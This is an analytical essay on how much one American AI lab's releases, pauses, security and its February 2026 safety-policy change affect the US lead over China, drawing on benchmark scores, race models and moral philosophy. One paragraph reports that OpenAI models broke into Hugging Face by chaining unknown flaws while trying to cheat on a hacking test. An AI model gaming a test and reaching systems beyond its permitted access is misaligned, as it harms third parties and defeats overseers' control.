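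If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, vetted defenders could still have used GPT-5.5 starting 16 days later. June's disclosures exceeded the old record by about 35 flaws a day, so a 16-day delay would have postponed the disclosure of some 560 flaws by about two weeks. This estimate of Anthropic's effect errs on the high side because it attributes the whole increase to AI. Poleg, who publishes a separate count for 20 software vendors, notes that the rise had already begun in February. Spending also rose, since Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in free use. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, found only one minor flaw with Mythos Preview.

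Finding flaws sooner also helps less if developers don't have time to fix them. Anthropic and outside security firms reviewed 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated serious and confirmed 1,587 as real, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. But The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that developers had patched only 97 flaws by then. Two more weeks of searching would mostly have added to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

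For the contest with China, the deadline that matters is when a Chinese model with similar skills arrives. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after the Mythos announcement. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. It did less well in Irregular's tests, completing three of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The US standards agency NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind.

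American defenders therefore had a little under five months to prepare, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI accounted for 16 days of that, about a ninth. If OpenAI had needed six months to catch up, as Anthropic expected, Anthropic's choice of partners would have determined who could prepare at all. One lab's decision can matter a great deal in such a case, but Anthropic badly misjudged how long its lead would last, even though it had strong reasons to study its rivals.

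### When AI speeds up AI research

A small lead could also grow if better models help a lab build its next ones faster. Suppose two labs follow the same path one month apart, and each gains 1.25 points a month on the ECI. If their models don't speed up their research, the gap between them stays at 1.25 points.

With feedback, suppose that each lab's pace doubles every *D* months. Its total progress after *t* months is then:

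progress = 1.25 × (D / ln 2) × (2^(t/D) − 1)

In the last of the table's three cases, the leader's pace doubles every six months and the rival's every nine, perhaps because the rival has fewer chips for experiments.

| Months from now | Gap without feedback | Gap if both double every 6 months | Lead in time if both double every 6 months | Lead in time if the rival doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
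| 0 | 1.25 points | 1.2 points | 1 month | 1 month |
| 6 | 1.25 points | 2.4 points | 1 month | 1.6 months |
| 12 | 1.25 points | 4.7 points | 1 month | 3.3 months |
| 18 | 1.25 points | 9.4 points | 1 month | 5.5 months |

Equal feedback makes the gap in points eight times as large after 18 months. But the rival follows the same path as the leader, so it still reaches every level one month later. The lead in time grows only if the rival's feedback is weaker. In that case, the original head start accounts for one month of the resulting 5.5-month lead, and the weaker feedback accounts for the rest.

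If the leader waits a month, it loses one month of lead with or without feedback, but with feedback that month amounts to far more capability later. A decision that weakened the feedback would do more damage. For example, a lab that stopped its researchers from using its best models for a long time would fall further behind every month. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September included this restriction, but it was too short to matter much.

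How strong was the feedback in 2026? Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need independent checking. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, and people did everything else at their old speed, research would speed up only by a factor of:

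1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

Doubling the pace would require Claude to take over half the work. The actual gain could be higher because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, but Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues likewise concluded that the feedback loops were too weak to sustain themselves, meaning each round of improvement would lead to a smaller one and the acceleration would fade.

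Faster progress on benchmarks does not prove feedback either. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but the data best fit a pattern in which reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then two to three times faster progress. These models appeared in late 2024, well before Claude led a noticeable share of Anthropic's research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also describes a test in which models played a complicated board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience, which a researcher needs to do.

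This evidence makes runaway compounding unlikely to explain the gap in 2026. It is a much weaker guide to 2027, because Claude's share of the work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

### When other labs copy the decision

By the earlier calculation, a four-week delay by Anthropic alone would not have changed the average US lead, but the same delay by all five labs would have set progress back by 23 days. One lab's decision can therefore matter if the other labs imitate it.

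Amodei tried to start this kind of imitation in September 2026 with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for other labs, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This shows that another lab can match a pledge within days. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than delaying a model, so OpenAI's promise is weak evidence that it would also copy a slowdown.

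Whether rivals would copy a slowdown depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the better model gets ahead of it. In the simplest version, the risk is constant from that point on. The value of each strategy, relative to current profit, then depends on four quantities:

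- *k* is the yearly growth in each firm's profit if both race.
- *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of racing speed.
- *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits.
- λ is the yearly risk of disaster once models get ahead of safety.

If the firms start level with safety research, racing forever is worth 1/(r − k + λ) to each of them, and staying level with it is worth 1/(r − gk). Both firms therefore do better by pacing themselves if:

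λ > (1 − g) × k

If racing raises profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half of racing speed, both firms are better off pacing once the yearly risk of disaster exceeds 10%. Even then, each firm might gain by racing while the other paces. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable at low risk and only pacing at high risk. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A believable move by one lab could have the largest effect in this middle range, because it could change what its rival expects.

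*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence on how people behave in such a race. The analysis covered 338 online participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and earn more money. The player who got furthest won a prize, but unsafe choices increased the winner's risk of losing everything. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

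The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. When the race was tied and a player had just chosen safely, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. A safe move by the opponent made players more likely to switch to the safe option. Players who had fallen behind also chose the unsafe option more often, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

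Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. They found the copying pattern afterwards, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a lab's mistakes can harm everyone. However, their computer model of the game supports one of Fudenberg and Koh's findings, that starting safely and then copying the opponent works best when the risk is high.

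The US lead shrinks if only American labs copy one another's restraint, but it need not if Chinese labs slow down too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. That resembles the American practice of restricting models with strong hacking skills, but Z.ai may have acted for its own reasons.

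### When a lab loses its model

Poor security at one lab can erase most of the US lead, even if that lab's models add nothing to it. On 30 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 made no difference to the lead because GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.3 points higher. But if a Chinese lab had stolen Claude Fable 5, the top score among models held by Chinese labs would have risen from 153.2 to 161.0, and the US lead would have dropped from 8.1 points to 0.3.

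Theft of an American model could narrow the gap by as much as that model's lead over the best Chinese model, regardless of how it compares with other American models. On that date, the lead was 8.1 points for OpenAI and 7.8 for Anthropic, but less than 2 for Google, Meta or xAI. A theft from either OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore erase about six months of the US lead, even if the other lab had good security.

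A simple example shows how much one lab's security could matter. Suppose each of the two labs has a 5% chance of losing its best model to China in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.8%

If one lab neglects its security and its own risk rises to 20%, the chance becomes:

1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%

Multiplying the increase of about 14 percentage points by six months of lead gives an expected loss of almost four weeks. Delaying every OpenAI release by four weeks would have shortened the lead by less, 16 days. The probabilities are invented, and a real estimate would need information that labs keep secret.

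The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's six-week training delay, which it used partly to fix security problems. At worst, the delay shortened the US lead by six weeks. If a theft would shorten the lead by six months, the delay would have to lower the chance of theft by about 23 percentage points to make up for that loss, or by about half as much if another American lab was only three weeks behind. A reduction that large is plausible only if the risk of theft was already serious.

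The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, suggests that the danger is not remote. Epoch AI reports that in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model broke into the company while trying to cheat on a hacking test. They combined at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The incident showed that a leading lab had weaknesses a skilled attacker could find, although the models did not steal OpenAI's weights for a rival.

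The loss from a theft would probably be temporary. A thief needs enough chips to run the model, and American labs would keep improving their models. If the thief could use the stolen model but not learn from it, the American lead would return to its old size in about six months. Stolen training methods could reduce the lead for longer, because Chinese labs could apply them to their next models. The lab could not undo the theft, just as a developer cannot withdraw weights it has published.

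### When few labs remain

A lab also matters more when its rivals disappear. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have contributed 6.2 points to the lead on 30 June 2026 instead of 0.3, and a four-week delay by OpenAI would have set the US back the full four weeks.

OpenAI had a lead of this kind in January 2025 and a smaller one in mid-May 2026. Both times, other American labs caught up within weeks. A merger, a bankruptcy or a long government ban on a lab's models could make the effect last much longer. If even one lab decided to leave the frontier, a leave-one-out estimate would show little effect on the gap, but the country could become dependent on the next lab's decisions.

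### When the best models stay private

Public scores cannot show this dependence if labs keep their best models to themselves. Suppose there are two American labs and one Chinese lab, with these invented scores:

| Situation | Lab A | Lab B | Chinese lab | US lead | Lab A's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public models only | 160 | 158 | 152 | 8 | 2 |
| Lab A has a better private model | 168 | 158 | 152 | 16 | 10 |
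| Lab B has a better private model | 160 | 168 | 152 | 16 | 0 |
| The Chinese lab has a better private model | 160 | 158 | 157 | 3 | 2 |

Lab A could account for most of a much larger lead or for none of it, and the actual lead could be almost gone. An outsider who sees only the public scores would think that Lab A adds 2 points to a lead of 8.

Mythos Preview caused similar confusion. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April put Anthropic several months ahead of OpenAI in hacking, while an early internal version gave it almost no lead. Epoch AI explains that some sceptics who said Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5 were often relying on tests of the early version.

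Secrecy also makes it harder for labs to copy one another's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is less stable when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model. If OpenAI had agreed to slow down and watched only for announcements, it would not have known for six weeks that Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview. Both companies have promised to admit evaluators, who could shorten this delay, but only if the companies let them tell others what they find.

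## If one lab's effect is small, does the China argument still justify its reversal?

Outside the special cases just described, one American lab's decision changes the lead over China by at most about half a month, and possibly not at all. A lab can accept that estimate and still defend its decision with arguments that benchmarks can't settle. It could argue that half a month matters a great deal if enough depends on the lead, or that a company has a duty to do its share even when its share makes no difference.

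### From the country to the company

Even if the United States must stay ahead in AI, it doesn't follow that a particular company must release its model sooner. Assuming that what is true of a whole is true of each part is called the fallacy of division. For example, a town may need a bakery that opens at five in the morning, but that doesn't mean each of its five bakeries must open then. When Google dropped its weapons pledge, its leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI but didn't show what Google's participation would add.

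Sometimes a national reason does apply to every company. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that people's contributions can combine into a shared result in different ways:

- The result can be the sum of the contributions. If five farms each send ten tons of grain to a famine, a farm that drops out reduces the relief by ten tons.
- The result can depend on the best contribution. If five teams are looking for the same vaccine, losing the team that would have finished second costs nothing.
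- The result can depend on the worst contribution. If five landowners each build part of a sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest part.

A lead in capability depends on the best contribution. If the five American labs have scores U₁ to U₅ and the best Chinese model has a score of C, then:

lead = max(U₁, U₂, U₃, U₄, U₅) − C

A lab behind the leader doesn't change the top score until it overtakes the leader. Security against theft, however, depends on every leading lab, because a thief needs to rob only one. The part–whole objection is therefore strong against a lab that says it must release faster for the country's sake, but much weaker against one that says it must guard its models for the same reason.

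The objection is that a reason for the country to protect its lead is a reason for one lab to act only if the lab's action makes a sufficient lead more likely, or if the lab has a duty to take part whether or not its action makes a difference.

### "Others will continue" and "China will win"

Labs often defend themselves by saying that others would carry on without them. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". Another common defense is that China would win if the lab stopped.

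These defenses conflict. If others would do the same work just as well and just as soon, the lab is replaceable, and the country loses little when it stops. If China would win, the lab is not replaceable, and stopping would make an enormous difference. Both defenses can be true only in certain situations, which depend on who the others are:

| Who continues when the lab stops | "Others will continue" | "The US lead shrinks" |
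|---|---|---|
| An equally good American lab | True | False |
| American labs that are several months behind | True | True, until they catch up |
| Only Chinese labs | True | True |

The last two rows describe real possibilities. In late January 2025, the best American model from any company other than OpenAI scored below DeepSeek's R1, so OpenAI could have made both claims. On 30 June 2026 it could not, because Anthropic's best model was only 0.3 points behind. A lab that makes both claims needs to say which American rivals it means and how far behind they are.

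A lab can also be replaceable in one respect but not in another. Suppose several labs can build a model that helps terrorists make a weapon, but only one can build the world's best model. If that lab stops, the others can still build the dangerous model, and the country's lead shrinks. The lab can consistently argue that stopping would hurt the country without making anyone safer, but it has to show both.

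### A small chance of a huge outcome

A lab can reply that even half a month matters when the stakes are high enough. Suppose the United States gains a decisive advantage if its lead is large enough at some critical moment, but nobody knows how large it has to be. The required lead could be anything from zero to 24 months, with every value equally likely. A lead of *L* months is then enough with probability L/24. A seven-month lead has a 29.2% chance of being enough and a lead of seven and a half months has a 31.3% chance, so the extra half month adds:

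0.5 ÷ 24 = 2.1%

This is a serious reply. If the advantage were worth $10 trillion to the United States, a 2.1% chance of it would be worth about $200 billion. An effect too small for the ECI to detect could therefore matter more than anything else a company does that year.

However, when we delayed each lab's releases by four weeks, only OpenAI's delay changed the US–China gap by about half a month. Google's changed it by five days, which would be worth 0.7% in this example. For Anthropic, Meta and xAI the change was zero, so it would be worth nothing however high the stakes were.

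The 2.1% also depends on treating every decisive margin in the range as equally likely. If the margin lay somewhere between six and nine months, adding half a month to a seven-month lead would raise the chance of a decisive advantage by 17 percentage points. If it lay entirely below six months or above nine, the extra half month would add nothing. Goldstein and Salib describe a contest in which AI 5% better than a rival's brings a 5% gain, and AI 10% better brings a 20% gain. If the chance of a decisive advantage likewise grew with the square of the lead, half a month would add about 1.3 points at a seven-month lead, 3.2 points at an 18-month lead and almost nothing between level rivals. Compounding could make an early half month worth more, but only if the rival's feedback is weaker.

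A lab that uses this sum for the benefits of haste has to use it for the risks as well. Suppose the same decision raises the chance of a catastrophe by *q*, and a catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as missing the decisive advantage. The decision is then worthwhile only if:

k × q < 2.1%

If the two outcomes are equally bad, the decision can add at most 2.1 percentage points of risk before it does more harm than good. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the other outcome, the limit is 0.2 points.

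Gan's model of three racing labs, described earlier, allows a rough comparison. When one lab almost stopped, the chance of a catastrophe fell from 75% to 57%, and the first American lab finished about two months later than it otherwise would have. Two months of lead are worth 8.3 points in our example, so the 18-point cut in risk would be worth more than twice as much if the stakes were equal. But if the real risks were a hundredth of Gan's, the cut would be only 0.18 points, far less than the value of the lead. The expected-value reply therefore shifts the argument from China to the size of the risk, which people at the labs also disagree about.

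The decision might also shrink the lead. A faster release could add half a month to the lead, or take half a month away because Chinese labs learn from it. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the expected gain is a tenth of a month. That is worth 0.4%, a fifth of the original figure. At even odds the expected gain is zero, and if a loss is more likely than a gain, the same high stakes count against the release.

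Anyone who takes a 2% chance this seriously should also care about policies with larger effects. Lobbying that raised by five percentage points the chance of ending China's offshore chip rental and smuggling would be worth 0.15 to 0.3 months of lead, or roughly 0.6 to 1.3% in this example, without making any American model riskier. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi (2025) applied a similar test to the Trump administration. He does not think winning should come first, but he argued that people who do should at least keep advanced chips away from China, and that more work on safety and security would help the United States win. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment that it makes little sense to urge people to follow a harmful goal more consistently. The objection to Zvi's advice is fair, but the test still shows whether someone applies the China argument evenly.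 Anthropic passes this particular test, since it campaigns for tighter chip controls.

### Sharing the credit

A lab could cite its share of the American lead rather than the difference it makes. Under the Shapley calculation, Anthropic gets credit for 3.4 of the 8.1 points of that lead on 30 June 2026, even though removing Anthropic would not have changed the lead. It is unclear whether a company should act on its share of the credit.

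In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Parfit argued that you should save the ten, because the miners will be rescued either way.

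A hundred people survive if you join, and 110 if you leave, so you should leave. If you count your share of the total instead, joining saves 25 lives and leaving saves ten, so you would join and let ten people die for no reason.

A lab with a close American rival is in a similar position. If it spends six weeks strengthening its defenses against theft, the rival keeps the American frontier where it was, and the country also gets better security. A lab that looked only at its share of the lead would think it was sacrificing a lot and would miss a way to help that gives up little. This holds only if a rival is ready, just as leaving the platform is right only if there is a fifth person.

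Parfit also thought that judging each act separately could excuse too much. In one example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, but together they kill him, and Parfit concluded that each acts wrongly. OpenAI and Anthropic could make a similar argument about the lead, because removing both would have cut it by 6.2 points on 30 June 2026. That gives them a reason not to stop together, but no reason for either to hurry while the other is still at the frontier.

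### Doing one's part

The defense from duty depends less on the size of the lab's effect. Most people think a citizen should vote, or should not dump oil in a river, even if one vote or one can of oil changes nothing. Perhaps a lab should likewise do its part to keep the country ahead. Philosophers have argued for 50 years about what could justify duties like this.

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" discusses a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would do it anyway. Glover also imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of any one bean, but they all go as hungry as they did the week before. Glover concludes that each bandit is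 responsible for a fraction of the harm, even if nobody can perceive that fraction.

Glover's argument is a good answer to anyone who says that a change too small for the ECI to detect counts for nothing, since a loss of five days is still a loss. But each of Glover's bandits takes something, and their thefts add up. When a lab in third place delays a release, the American lead may not shrink at all, because the best American score stays the same.

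In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), Shelly Kagan considered acts that usually do nothing but occasionally have a large effect. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of the purchase is one more chicken ordered. In our 2.1% example, half a month likewise usually changes nothing but occasionally decides the outcome.

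Mark Budolfson replied in 2019 that real supply chains contain slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and suppliers don't respond to every small change in sales, so the expected effect of one purchase can be far smaller than the average effect. Rival labs give the American frontier similar slack. When Claude Fable 5 was unavailable in June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro kept the public frontier where it was. Dividing the national lead by the number of labs would therefore overstate what most labs add. The half-month figure for OpenAI already allows for this slack, because we kept the rivals' actual releases in the record.

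Julia Nefsky's argument is the most useful one for labs. In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), she argues that an act can help bring about a result without changing whether it happens. The act can help if the result might fail to happen at least partly because too few people act that way. On this view, if the United States might lose its lead because too few of its labs work hard enough, a lab that works harder is helping, even if the lead would have survived without its extra effort.

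American AI probably isn't short of effort. The evidence suggests that chips, distillation and theft threaten its lead more than five companies moving too slowly. Nefsky's reasoning also supports restraint. If a catastrophe might happen partly because too few labs were careful, each careful lab helps to prevent it, whatever its rivals do. A company that uses this reasoning to justify hurrying can't also say, as Kaplan did, that stopping would not help anyone.

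A duty to take part also requires a joint effort with some agreed division of work. A soldier holds his position as part of a plan that depends on him. American labs compete for the same customers and staff, and no plan requires any of them to release a model in May instead of June. If the government asked a particular lab to do a particular job, the lab would have a much stronger case that it had a duty to do it, though it would still have to ask whether the job was worth doing.

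### "What if every lab refused?"

If every American lab stopped work, Chinese labs would take the lead within months or a few years. Doesn't that give each lab a reason to continue?

Asking what would happen if every lab refused is a poor way to decide what one lab should do when most others will not refuse. If nobody farmed, everyone would starve, but no particular person has a duty to become a farmer, because enough other people already farm.

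What each lab refuses to do also matters. If all five labs had released their models four weeks later, the average lead would have shrunk by only 23 days of progress. If every lab had kept Anthropic's two contract restrictions, the Pentagon would have had no American frontier model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Whether that would have weakened the country depends on the value of those two uses, since the military could still have used AI for everything else.

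It is as fair to ask what would happen if every lab hurried as to ask what would happen if every lab refused. In Gan's model, a common rule cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If China would take the lead when every lab refused, and serious danger would follow when every lab hurried, it is sensible to conclude that the labs need a common limit that leaves the United States with whatever lead it requires. A single lab can't use either question to decide what to do before such a limit exists.

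Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no company could slow AI development without help from regulators. In his November essay, Amodei proposed principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. According to thezvi, he presented five elements as a minimum for any effective law.

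### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's change to its safety policy is a useful test of these arguments because the company explained its reasons at length. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked levels of capability to safeguards. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have certain protections in place before it trained or released the model. If it could not have them ready in time, it would pause.

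On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version that no longer contains the pledge. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved protection against theft by powerful states, for instance, from its own commitments to the recommendations. It kept all the safeguards already in place and promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals.

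The old pledge was less firm than many people believed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes an escape clause in a footnote. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the clause to cover any competitor about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Strictly speaking, Anthropic never had an unconditional pledge to drop, although Williams and Freund say it gave the impression of one and failed to correct it.

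They say the practical change is in the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will add more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

### Competitors in general, with no mention of China

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does not mention China. In the introduction, Anthropic attributes the change in policy to a "collective action problem", meaning that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

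Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level of security against theft was not yet possible. Anthropic noted that governments had begun to put competitiveness first, but it did not give competition with China as a reason for the change.

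Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He declined to name them, so they could be American, Chinese or both.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that the danger is contained. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good. The second is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong safety case for its own model or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

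Anthropic's promise to wait when it is ahead fits poorly with the China argument. A company that cared mainly about the national lead would be most willing to pause when another American lab was close behind, since that lab would keep advancing the frontier, and least willing when it was far ahead of other American labs. The promise makes more sense as a way to reduce risk, because a leader without close rivals can slow down without letting a less careful company overtake it.

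People who defend the February change as a response to China are therefore supplying a reason Anthropic did not give. It would also have been a weak reason, because Claude Opus 4.6 was almost level with OpenAI's best model that month. If Anthropic had paused its releases, the public American frontier would have stayed where it was. Anthropic's lead in hacking came later and was brief.

### Does the argument from competitors do better?

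Anthropic's actual argument is that other companies could replace it in building dangerous models, but that it would be hard or impossible to replace in making them safer. Both claims can be true, so this argument avoids part of the conflict between the two common defenses. These claims need different evidence from the China argument, because the effect to measure is how much the world's risk would change if Anthropic paused.

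There is some evidence that Anthropic influences other companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so. But Anthropic can't assume that its example matters only when it makes a promise. If rivals copied the original policy, they may also copy its weakening, and Williams and Freund worry that some will do so without adding the new reports.

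Karnofsky answers that the old pledges were doing little good, because he doubts that any frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer that all hold back but each gains by not doing so. He thinks some companies would rather race no matter what the others do. If he is right, one lab's restraint is less likely to spread, and a voluntary agreement probably would not work either, which strengthens the case for binding rules. Williams and Freund draw this conclusion from Anthropic's own reasoning and think Anthropic has done less to get stronger regulation than the conclusion calls for.

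Anthropic's policy includes a check on the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic relies heavily on this argument to proceed, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision, and Anthropic must explain how its rivals compare. If a lab doesn't count risks that its rivals would have created anyway, it also shouldn't count as a benefit the national lead that they would have provided anyway.

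Anthropic's later conduct suggests that pausing alone is sometimes worthwhile. In April 2026 it added a statement that it might pause in cases the policy did not cover, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It paused in November because, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. No common rule required the pause, and its competitors had not stopped. A short pause by a company that remains near the frontier is compatible with the February argument, which concerned falling behind, but is hard to reconcile with the broader claim that one company's pause would help nobody.

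### What a failed justification leaves open

A bad argument for a decision is little evidence of whether the speaker believes it. People can easily move from "the country must lead" to "we must lead" without noticing that the second doesn't follow from the first, especially if they spend their days trying to beat a rival. Outsiders could also easily misjudge Anthropic's motives from the timing of its change. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, long before Defense Secretary Hegseth's dispute with the company over restrictions on Claude. But Anthropic published its new policy on the day Hegseth met its leaders to demand fewer restrictions, which might suggest that it gave way to pressure.

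A lab can also have good reasons for a reversal that have nothing to do with China. Karnofsky argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring a model dangerous could have forced the company to stop, so he says staff felt pressure to conclude that their models were below the threshold or that their safeguards were good enough. He also thinks the policy directed effort away from more useful work and towards security goals that nobody could reach in time. Karnofsky led the rewrite, but his claims would justify at least part of the change even if China had no AI industry. Williams and Freund were initially critical but came to see the change more favorably, partly because they think honesty about limits is better than a promise the company would not keep.

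The part–whole objection also does not show that the United States is wrong to want a lead. Chip controls slow many Chinese labs at once, so their effect does not depend on which American company is ahead. Critics who think the national goal is mistaken need a separate argument, such as Goldstein and Salib's argument that two evenly matched countries would do better to stop racing and build advanced AI together. A government could reject that proposal, keep its chip controls and still tell a lab that the national lead does not depend on that lab's next release.
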